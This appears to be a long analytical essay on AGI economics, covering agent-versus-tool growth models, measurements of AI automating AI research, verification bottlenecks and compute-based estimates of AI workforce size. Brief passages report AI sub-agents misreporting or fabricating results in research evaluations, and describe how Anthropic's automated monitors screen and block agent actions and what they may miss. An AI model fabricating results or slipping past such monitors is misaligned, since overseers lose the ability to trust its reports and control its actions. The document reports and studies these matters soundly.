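*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, models an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045 under two extreme assumptions. In "Tool World", AI only assists people. In "Agent World", AI agents work and do research on their own, and firms can create more of them by buying compute.

Output in both worlds comes from capital, labour and the stock of ideas. Labour in Agent World is the number of human workers plus agents, with each agent counting as 1 to 10 workers. Research effort in Tool World is the number of human researchers times a factor between 1.1 and 1.9. In Agent World it is the number of human researchers plus agents, with each agent counting as 1 to 20 researchers. The number of agents is proportional to the stock of AI hardware. Starting in some year between 2026 and 2030, each unit of hardware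 also supports more agents as computing gets cheaper.

Sytsma had little evidence for many of these values, so he ran the model 1,000 times with different draws from the ranges.

| | No AI | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean annual growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median annual growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Mean GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) | 1 | 1.03 | 3.68 |

Agent World grew faster than Tool World by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6. The gap exceeded 10 points in some runs. In about 2 per cent of runs, Tool World grew slightly faster because the agents were inefficient and short of compute.

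On average, Agent World's economy is about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's by 2045, but a minority of runs with explosive growth pull that average up. At the median growth rates, GDP grows over 20 years by a factor of about 2.5 in Agent World and 1.5 in Tool World, so the ratio in a typical run is closer to 1.7.

Much of the gap follows from how Sytsma defines the two worlds. He calls the result unsurprising, because human population growth is by definition the bottleneck in Tool World. The model draws the tool factor once and holds it constant for 20 years, which leaves out Engelbart's idea that tools could help to build better tools. Even the factor's upper limit of 1.9 is far below the 6.7 that Licklider's log would imply. Tools also affect ordinary workers only through the ideas that researchers find, so an accountant with better software produces no more until research raises productivity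 everywhere. Agents are never worse than the average person, although Sytsma accepts that existing AI may be. A fairer comparison would let the tool factor grow and let agents start below human level.

The simulations are more useful for showing what determines the size of the gain. The number of agents that a unit of compute can support mattered most, followed by spending on compute and each agent's research ability. Sytsma let the first vary a thousandfold and calls it "highly speculative". If agents need a lot of compute, Agent World loses most of its advantage.

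He also reports a threshold. Economies where agents made up less than a quarter of researchers gained little, while those where agents made up at least 90 per cent were growing far faster than Tool World by 2045. (The report gives the difference as more than 15, 25 or 30 percentage points in different places.) Sytsma concludes that partial adoption may capture only a fraction of the benefits. But arithmetic explains much of the pattern. If agents are as good as people, total research effort equals human effort divided by the human share of researchers. The total is therefore twice human effort when agents are half of all researchers, ten times at 90 per cent and a hundred times at 99. A high share of agents mostly indicates that there are a lot of them, so the pattern does not show that a country gains by removing people from research.

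The model also assumes that agents are safe and do what people want, which is close to Good's condition. Sytsma calculates that Tool World's safety and other benefits would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times one year's GDP to make up for the output lost by 2045. The lower figure applies to a society that strongly dislikes risk. He considers this a low bar given the possibility of catastrophe, though the required sum would grow if the calculation ran past 2045.

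### A difference of degree or of kind

Sytsma notes that the real economy will probably lie somewhere between his two worlds. One could even argue that a tool gradually becomes a substitute. With *a* = 1/(1 − m), a machine that does 99.9 per cent of the work lets 1,000 researchers do the work of a million, as many as they would match with a substitute at N = 999,000. Each time the human share of the work halves, *a* doubles, and this can continue without that share ever reaching zero. Korinek and Suh describe a similar "business-as-usual" scenario, in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks in each period. Output and wages then rise forever, at about the pace of the past century. On this view, AGI would continue the long process of mechanisation.

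Some effects of full substitution can also appear while people are still needed for certain tasks. In Korinek and Suh's model, if automation outpaces investment, there are too few machines to fill all the tasks that machines can do. Some people then have to work in those tasks, and wages fall to what a machine earns for the same work. In one scenario, wages collapse after a burst of automation, then recover once there are enough machines to make people scarce again in the remaining tasks.

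The reply is that this recovery depends on some tasks being left for people. As long as people do even 0.1 per cent of the work, every discovery uses some human time, and once compute is plentiful, more of it adds nothing. If machines do all the work, that limit disappears. Korinek and Suh show the same abrupt change in wages. While some tasks need people, wages can lie anywhere in a range that widens as automation advances, and more investment raises them within that range. Once no task needs people, only one wage is possible, and a person earns what a machine earns for the same work. A society could avoid that by reserving some jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, but it would lose some output.

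Which side is right depends on how scarce compute is. If a laboratory can afford only a few copies, it matters little whether AI can do 99 per cent of the work or all of it, because the laboratory's people have time to do the rest. With a million copies, the 1 per cent left to people limits how much gets done. The argument about AGI depends on there being very large numbers of copies, so it holds only if AI can do all of the work, or so nearly all that people can keep up with what the copies produce. The task most likely to remain for people is judging whether the machine's results are any good, which Licklider reserved for them in 1960.

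## Judgement and checking in AI-run research

At the leading AI companies, people still choose what to work on and do the judging that Licklider reserved for them, but AI now does much of the work in between. Premise 2 requires AI to do all of it, which means choosing a question and a way to attack it, carrying out the work, and checking whether the result is right and worth having. The most detailed evidence comes from research on AI itself, because the companies that build the models use them there every day and have begun to publish figures. Those companies have products to sell, so it matters who took each measurement and how.

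### Carrying out the work

Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 post, that its Claude AI models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to its codebase in May. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company first released its coding agent. Anthropic counts lines of production code that it can trace to Claude, and considers the count conservative because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other software, not people. The typical engineer also added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since more lines can simply mean a longer program.

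In September Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index grades work on a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works alone). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5, where AI would have to identify a problem, then develop, test and deploy a solution without human help.

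Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks in its internal records for July 2026, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them in the most detailed tier. Claude then investigated how people and AI do each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. Anthropic's own models therefore rated Claude's work. If the same kind of rater judged both months, any generosity would raise both figures, so the increase from under 1 per cent is more convincing than the 26 per cent figure itself. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its own staff. They could repeat the ratings by hand on a sample.

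Work at AL4 still needs a supervisor, so it would fail the test of what happens when the people leave.

In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system to which people can delegate clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled person several days, while they stay in charge of the work. Yet in the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. This figure excludes failed tasks, and an AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded.

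By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. A day that an agent spends on a dead end also counts towards the total. OpenAI's next goal, for March 2028, is an automated researcher that Fortune (2026) says could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision.

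### How much faster research has become

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with its best model, compared with what they would produce without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower, because developers tend to overestimate it. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, concluded that an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report, gave little evidence about the level of risk. It objected to the sample size, the level of detail in the questions and the way Anthropic had framed them.

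Estimates for research as a whole are much lower than four. Anthropic wrote in August that AI had made its internal research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the speed had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The most recent estimate, from METR, is that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast on certain tasks in 2026 as in previous years, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), published in late November. Researchers estimate that increased use of AI in research and development could account for about 80 per cent of that acceleration.

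Taken at face value, this means that models would have improved at 1.2 times the old rate without the extra AI but actually improved at twice the old rate, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That fits Anthropic's statement in August, although one measures the speed of a company's research and the other measures the improvement of its models on selected tasks. In the formula for a tool, a laboratory would get a multiplier of about 1.7 if AI did 40 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed.

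Writing code is only part of research, which may be why a gain of that size looks small for a company where AI writes four fifths of the code. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, appeal to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. If researchers spend 30 per cent of their time writing code and AI makes that part a hundred times as fast, research as a whole becomes only 1.4 times as fast.

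### Questions with a score and questions without one

AI agents do best when their success can be measured with a number. Anthropic runs the same test on each new model. The model gets code that trains a small AI system and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so it shouldn't be read as a speed-up of real training. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's automated experiments on a small model's training code also use a numerical measure of success.

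Anthropic also published a project in April 2026 that was much more open-ended but still had a score. The problem was whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0 per cent meant matching the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100 per cent meant matching the strong model after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 per cent in roughly a week. Claude agents that proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings reached 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute.

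People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents decided what to try and designed every experiment. The comparison favours the agents, because two people working ordinary hours for a week put in about 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total. Anthropic adds that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions without a score. They gave an AI agent the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. In what they call a "shadow evaluation", they then asked those researchers to grade the agent's writing as if they were reviewing for the conference. The agent couldn't look up the unpublished answers, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

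One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 to spend on running the model, separate credits for chips, its own computer and web access. It had five days, which the team later extended to six.

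| | Personas | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| Grade from the original authors (1 to 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Share of the model budget used | Just over a third | About 40% |
| Early decisions | Settled on a method after 5 hours, having planned 42 | Ruled out six approaches within 14 hours |
| Works cited, against the original paper | 16 against 52 | 36 against 69 |

The agents did the engineering almost unaided, though the team had to fix one bug in the software that ran them. They repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and reviewed the literature well enough to impress the graders. Nine of the eleven collaborators who gave predictions had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

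The agents were bad at deciding what to do next. Their first hypotheses resembled the graders' own early ideas, but the agents tested these on small, hand-picked or artificial data and dropped them when the tests failed. The agent working on tables tried a few signals, found none that worked, and concluded that no such signal existed, which its grader, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap". When AI reviewers criticised the design of the experiments, the agents added caveats to their conclusions but did not change the experiments. Neither agent started over, although each had most of its money and time left.

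Kirgis and colleagues reran the tables question with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own software. That agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. It did find a real dataset, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes to its data.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The team told the agents to produce a paper and gave them no way to report that they had nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed one agent towards its negative result. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited the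 model's abilities in frontier AI research. The graders' preferences probably don't explain grades as low as 1 and 2 out of 6, but the study can't show how often agents fail like this, or whether a stronger model would.

The difference between the two projects is probably due more to the score than to the models. An agent with a score can try a hundred ideas and keep the one that works. Without one, it has to judge whether a test failed because the idea was bad or because the test was, and the agents in the shadow evaluations did this poorly.

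### Research taste

Researchers use "taste" to mean the ability to tell which problems matter, which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end. Anthropic thinks people have the advantage here for now. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of research work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction, even in August 2026.

Anthropic has tried to measure part of this ability. It picked out 129 moments from working sessions between January and March 2026 when one of its researchers, investigating an open problem with Claude's help, took an unhelpful direction. It showed various Claude models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51 per cent of the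 time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64 per cent of the time.

These were moments when the person is known to have chosen badly, so a fairly ordinary alternative would often look better. Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and there the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. Combining the two results roughly, the April model would win about 42 per cent of the time overall if half of all the researchers' decisions were flawed. It would draw level with them only if about two thirds were. The improvement from 51 to 64 per cent in five months is better evidence for Anthropic's optimism than the 64 per cent itself.

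The test also concerns the next step in an investigation that someone has already begun. People supplied the question in the shadow evaluations and the project on weak supervisors, so none of these studies measured whether AI can choose a question worth asking.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters for premise 2. Anthropic argues that paradigm-shifting ideas in AI arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, and fixing it, which Claude does well. It adds that AI may lack taste only for a time, as it once lacked the ability to explain jokes. Kapoor and Narayanan expect fast progress wherever success is easy to measure, such as in making AI systems cheaper to run, but doubt that this would add up to explosive progress in general. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of frontier AI development depends on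 open-ended research.

Anthropic also makes a more cautious argument that doesn't depend on Claude acquiring taste. If setting the direction is only a single-digit percentage of the work and Claude does everything else, each researcher can steer far more work. If people have to do 5 per cent of the work and AI does the rest instantly, the formula for a tool gives an *a* of 20, far above a multiplier of 1.7. But AI would still be a tool, and more copies would add nothing once people had no time left to direct them.

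### Human checking as the limit

Anthropic reports that Claude produces so much code that human review has become a new bottleneck. The company's staff also have far more new ideas and projects than they can pursue.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* generalises the point to the whole economy. Catalini, Hui and Wu compare the cost of having a machine do a task with the cost of having a person verify the result. The cost of doing the task falls quickly as compute gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates, but verification is limited by human time and by how long it takes to find out whether something worked. They conclude that people's capacity to verify what machines have done will replace a shortage of intelligence as the binding constraint on growth.

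They think the early history of AI products already fits this pattern. The first successes were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds. Longer and riskier tasks cost much more to check. They see a danger in work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, because companies may automate it without verifying it.

An example shows why a company might do that. Suppose an agent's result is right 90% of the time, earns $1,000 when it is right and loses $4,000 when it is wrong. Using every result unchecked brings in $500 on average. A check that catches every error brings in $900 minus the cost of the check, so checking pays only if it costs less than $400. An expert's time does not get cheaper as agents take on longer tasks, so more results may cost over $400 to check. If the $4,000 loss falls on customers, or on other researchers who build on the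 mistake, the company makes $900 on average from an unchecked result and has no financial reason to check.

Catalini, Hui and Wu also expect the supply of good checkers to shrink. People learn to judge work by first doing its routine parts, so a profession that gives its junior work to AI will train fewer senior people. The remaining experts may speed up the decline by turning what they know into training data. Catalini, Hui and Wu suggest that AI could offset some of the loss by giving people practice that helps them master a field faster. There are no reliable estimates of the size of either effect yet, so it is hard to say how the number of capable checkers will change.

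### AI as the checker

Checking is cognitive labour, so a system that met the definition of AGI could check results as well as a skilled person can. The argument that human checking will limit progress therefore needs a further claim. This could be that AI will become good at producing results long before it becomes good at checking them, or that people will want a human to be responsible for the results however good the machines are.

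The first claim depends on whether different machines make the same mistakes. Catalini, Hui and Wu warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because the checker shares the blind spots of the system it checks. If 10 per cent of an agent's results contain an error and a reviewer catches 80 per cent of the errors, 2 per cent of the results are still wrong after review. A second, equally good reviewer that makes unrelated mistakes reduces this to 0.4 per cent. A second reviewer with the same blind spots as the first leaves it at 2 per cent, although each wrong result now has two approvals.

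There is some evidence that AI can catch what people miss. Anthropic estimates that an automated Claude review of every change to its code would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Its engineers wrote those bugs, and its checks at the time missed them. But this mostly shows that AI and people have different blind spots. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, and a Claude reviewer may share many more blind spots with Claude than with a human engineer. The estimate also leaves out false alarms, which matter because a reviewer that flagged every change would have caught all of the bugs.

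The shadow evaluations give a more direct test, with mixed results. In five cases an agent's helpers misreported or made up a result, and the lead agent, which had been told to double-check their work, found the problem each time. The AI reviewers were more lenient than the human graders but raised many of the same objections. However, they listed the fatal flaws among many minor ones, and the agents treated all the flaws as about equally important. Kirgis and colleagues also point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. Testing whether AI can judge research would require giving it both good and bad papers and comparing its verdicts with those of experts who did not know which papers came from AI.

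Human judgement of research is not a very high standard for AI to meet. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second run of the process. If AI reviewers made independent errors, averaging many reviews might already give more consistent decisions than a conference committee does. But consistent decisions can still be wrong, and reviewers built on the same model are unlikely to err independently.

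AI already does most of the checking in one area, the monitoring of agents for dangerous behaviour. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint. An automated monitor examined every action before it took effect, more than a billion decisions that month, and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system reviews what agents have already done, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and passes about 50 of the most serious to people. This arrangement needs very little human time, but it looks for harmful actions, not wrong conclusions. Human reviewers also learn little from the 50 transcripts about what the monitors missed. To find that out, people would have to read a random sample of unflagged transcripts.

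The second claim, that people will want a human to answer for the result, is more about responsibility than ability. Catalini, Hui and Wu expect businesses to grow up around insuring the outcomes of AI work. If that happens, a person or company can take responsibility without reading every result, just as a car insurer covers a driver without watching each journey. But car insurers set their prices using records of millions of accidents, and no comparable record exists yet for research that AI has both done and checked by itself.

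## How many copies of a trained system can run

Once a company has trained a model, it can run copies on any chips with enough memory to hold it, and each extra copy lowers the training cost per copy. If training costs $1 billion and the company runs 10,000 copies for a year, training adds $100,000 to the cost of each copy. If it runs a million copies, training adds $1,000 to each.

Scientists can't be copied the way a trained system can. Each one needs around two decades of schooling, and teaching one doesn't make the next any quicker to teach. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that physical production has always been limited mainly by the impossibility of manufacturing workers, since extra machines are useless without people to run them. With AI that could do cognitive work, a company could add workers by buying chips. The world's stock of AI computing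 power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate it grows sixfold in 18 months, while the number of American researchers took 57 years to grow that much.

### A formula and a worked example

The number of copies depends on three quantities:

N = A × K / c

N is the number of copies that can run at once, each doing the work of one person. K is the available inference compute, in operations per second, and c is the number of operations per second a copy needs to work as fast as a person. A is the efficiency of the algorithms, which starts at 1 and reaches 2 when better software does the same work with half the operations.

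Estimating K mostly means counting chips, but c is much harder to estimate. One approach is to assume that a copy needs as much computing as a human brain. A common guess for the brain is 10^15 (one quadrillion) operations a second, but this figure is uncertain and could easily be ten times too high.

Suppose a company has just finished training a model and uses the same chips to run copies of it. The example rests on four assumptions:

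- Training took 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly what Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI.
- The chips do as many operations a second when they run copies as they did in training.
- The algorithms don't improve, so A is 1.
- A copy needs 10^15 operations a second.

A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so one copy running at 10^15 operations a second uses about 3.15 × 10^22 operations in a year. Dividing the number of operations used in training by this gives about 16,000 copy-years. If a copy needs only 10^14 operations a second, the result is about 160,000 copy-years.

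To turn copy-years into copies, we also need to know how long training took. If it took 100 days, the chips could run about 58,000 copies at once at the higher value of c, or 580,000 at the lower one. Copies can also run around the clock. A copy-year has 8,760 hours and a year of full-time work has about 2,000, so 16,000 copy-years contain about as many hours as 70,000 years of full-time work.

The second assumption is generous, because chips usually spend more time waiting for data when they run a model than when they train one. The last assumption matters most, because it changes the answer tenfold and has the least evidence.

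In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then a head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave a much bigger number in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He wrote that whoever built the first human-level AI could use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. At 10^14 operations a second per copy, that number implies a training run of about 10^30 operations, 2,000 times as many as in the example. The more compute it takes to train AGI, the more copies its developer can run when training ends. If AGI takes less compute to train, it will arrive sooner but with fewer copies.

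### How fast the three quantities change

By January 2026 the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, a chip researchers often use as a unit, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. But computing power is a poor guide to how many agents the chips can run. At each step, an agent rereads a long record of its instructions, the files it has opened and its own earlier reasoning. How quickly a chip can read that record from memory often matters more than how quickly it can calculate.

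According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, measured by an index that takes memory into account, while the chips' peak speed in simple arithmetic grew 2.6 times. The index assumes an agent with a record of 262,000 tokens (a token is a piece of text, on average about three quarters of an English word) that adds about 1,000 more with each request. A Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), adds that when Epoch checked the index on a real model, Nvidia's GB300 chip achieved only about half the predicted rate. If other chips fall short by a similar margin, the index overstates the number of agents that can run but not the growth rate.

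The same report gives reasons to expect slower growth. A chip's modelled capacity rose eightfold from Nvidia's H200 to the GB300, but Epoch expects it to rise only about 2.2-fold in the next step.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers a measure of A based on training time. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the time it takes to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700, or about 2.5 a year. There is no equally clean measure for running a model, so researchers look at prices. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists an estimate that the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, averaged over five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. Better algorithms don't explain all of that fall, because chips also got cheaper over the same period and AI companies may have accepted smaller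 profits.

Prices combine all these effects, so it can be easier to estimate the number of copies by dividing a company's inference budget by the price of running one copy. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year. If inference keeps the same share of that spending and the price of a fixed level of ability falls 13-fold in a year, Anthropic could then run about 52 times as many copies of a model as good as its current one.

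In practice it will probably use a better model that costs more to run, so c goes up. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that much of the progress on advanced tests was possible only with costlier models. Newer models reason for longer before they answer, and agents raise the cost further. According to the publisher O'Reilly, one task can turn into dozens of calls to the model as the agent searches, uses tools and checks its own work. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long tasks of this kind now dominate the traffic of AI companies.

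The number of copies of a given model that can run rises very quickly, but the number of copies of the best available model rises much more slowly. Only the best models are likely to do original research, so the slower rate is probably the one that matters for premise 3.

Token prices can be misleading for the same reason. American businesses paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 and 68 cents by September, according to data from the payments company Ramp reported by Fortune. Part of the fall came from customers switching to cheaper models, as the most advanced models' share of usage fell from 53 to 45 per cent in about a month. Tokens at half the price also save nothing if a task takes twice as many.

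Some evidence suggests that costs aren't rising faster than ability. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, counted only the tasks that AI could do for less than a set fraction of a person's pay. The length of those tasks still doubled about every three months, whatever the fraction. The group warns that AI may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of any given length, in which case the result would make the models look better than they are.

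### Published estimates of the digital workforce

Researchers can estimate N without guessing what the brain does. In October 2025, for example, Epoch AI asked how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run on the tasks that GPT-5 could do.

Epoch first estimated OpenAI's daily token output. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s for running models, or about 10^25 operations a day after allowing for idle time. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate estimate from ChatGPT's message counts gave 20 trillion, and Epoch settled on a middle value of 19 trillion.

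Epoch then estimated in two ways how many tokens equal a person's working day. The first was based on the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in eight hours. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens would equal 80 million workers. The second was based on GPT-5, which used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. That makes a working day 0.8 to 8 million tokens, so OpenAI had the equivalent of 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch combined the two into a central estimate of 7 million, with a range from 400,000 to 300 million.

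By the brain method, which assumes 10^15 operations a second per brain, OpenAI's chips could match only about 100,000 brains, a seventieth of Epoch's estimate. (Epoch's post gives the gap as 500-fold, which doesn't fit its own numbers.) Working backwards from the software tasks suggests that GPT-5 needed between 3 × 10^12 and 2 × 10^14 operations a second to keep pace with a person. A brain's worth of computing therefore looks like far more than a copy needs, at least for tasks the model can already do. For tasks it can't do, no amount of compute is enough, which is the case Restrepo represents with an infinite number.

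Milkweed's *Compute as People* provides a rough check from older data. On tasks that models could already solve, an H100 did an hour of expert labour in half an hour. At that rate, OpenAI's 480,000 H100s would replace about 2.9 million people working eight hours a day, well inside Epoch's range.

01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, estimates that global computing power could support 6.8 million AI workers in early 2026. It assumes that each worker produces 57.6 million tokens a month, which is within the range Epoch found for software tasks, and that cloud services run at half their capacity. Epoch's central figure is similar but covers only OpenAI, so if the blog's estimate is right, Epoch's is too high by a large factor.

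The best-known description of such a workforce is Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter", from a 2024 essay. He expected that by about 2027 the computers that had trained a powerful AI could run millions of copies of it, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. If c is 10^14, a million copies at ten times human speed would need 10^21 operations a second, about 17 times what the chips in the worked example can do. If the largest clusters grow at the same rate as the world's chip stock, they would reach that speed about two and a half years after Grok 4, in late 2027 or early 2028. At a c of 10^15, it would take two years longer. Amodei's date is therefore plausible for the number of copies, but the formula can't be used to judge whether they would be geniuses.

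*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents could run on the AI chips that can be made with the memory chips manufacturers expect to ship between 2025 and 2027. The estimate is between 33 and 171 million agents at once on the most capable current models, or billions on cheaper ones. Running day and night, 33 million agents would work as many hours as about 140 million people working 40 hours a week.

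| Estimate | What it covers | Size of the workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2022 | The compute that trained the first human-level AI | Several hundred million for a year |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | OpenAI's inference chips | 7 million (0.4 to 300 million) |
| 01.me, early 2026 | The whole world | 6.8 million |
| Li and Bye, October 2026 | Hardware from memory shipped in 2025 to 2027 | 33 to 171 million at once |

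Li and Bye's figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because companies will use some of those chips for training, and slow construction of data centres could leave others unused in warehouses. The figure also counts agents, and one agent may not do the same amount of work as one person.

### More copies or faster copies

A company can use the same chips to run many copies at ordinary speed or fewer at high speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of how AI might develop, projects that a leading company will run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, using 6 per cent of its compute. In principle, those chips could run 50 million copies at human speed.

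Running fewer copies at higher speed isn't quite a one-for-one exchange. A chip processes requests from many copies at once, and answering each request sooner means processing fewer together, which usually lowers total output. Specialised chips reduce this loss. O'Reilly reports that a fast mode of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running on Cerebras chips, produces around 750 tokens a second, about 14 times the normal pace.

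At the normal pace of about 54 tokens a second, a model that uses as many tokens as GPT-5 did on the software tasks would take between half an hour and five hours to do what a person does in one hour. At 750 tokens a second, it would take between 2 and 22 minutes. These times exclude any wait for programs to run, which a faster model would not shorten.

Speed helps most when each step depends on the one before, as in writing a long proof or fixing a hard bug. Extra copies help when the work splits into independent pieces, such as reading 10,000 papers, though they waste some effort when they duplicate one another's work. If faster copies and extra copies cost the same, a research laboratory would usually do better with the faster ones, since a fast copy can also do independent pieces one after another.

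### The price of a copy-hour

Using GPT-5's 2025 prices, Epoch estimated that an hour's worth of debugging cost between $1 and $10, against $50 to $100 for a software engineer. The investment firm Cota Capital quotes a list price of $8.60 an hour to rent one of Nvidia's B200 chips. At that price, a copy would cost less than the engineer unless it needed more than about 6 to 12 chip-hours to do an hour of the engineer's work.

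Binder argues that even if the first AGI cost as much as the people it replaced, it would cost a fraction as much within a year. At the 13-fold annual fall in price, work that cost $75 an hour would drop to about $6 an hour after a year. But that rate was measured on tests with clear answers, and nobody has shown that it holds for months of open-ended research.

Copies also might not stay this cheap. If a chip that rents for $8.60 an hour could do $75 of research in that time, every company would want more chips, and rents would rise until much of the difference went to the chips' owners. Rents would fall again only as factories caught up with demand. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), demand for tokens already seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

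A laboratory that owns its chips also bears this cost, because each copy it assigns to research takes chips away from paying customers. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* offers an "extremely rough" guess that AI companies spend about 60 per cent of their compute on customers, 30 per cent on training the next model and 10 per cent on experiments. It also criticises the common assumption that a company will run millions of AI researchers on the cluster that trained them, since the company would then have nowhere to train their successor. The same objection applies to the worked example above, because the chips can't run 58,000 copies and train the next model at the same time.

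Companies can avoid the choice for a time by getting more chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025, and their share has been rising. Epoch notes that once they use most of the world's chips, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production does. Spending on AI infrastructure is already close to $1 trillion a year, so speeding up production further would take a dramatic change in the economy.

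### Memory and electricity

Memory is now the tightest limit on chip production. An AI chip keeps the model and a record of each agent it serves in stacks of very fast memory beside the processor. If the model and records no longer fit, the operator has to run fewer agents, shorten their records or move some of the data to slower memory.

Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90 per cent of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory and a similar share of the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor. They used only about 12 per cent of advanced processor production. These companies could therefore get more processors by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops, but they already use almost all the memory, so getting much more of it requires new factories.

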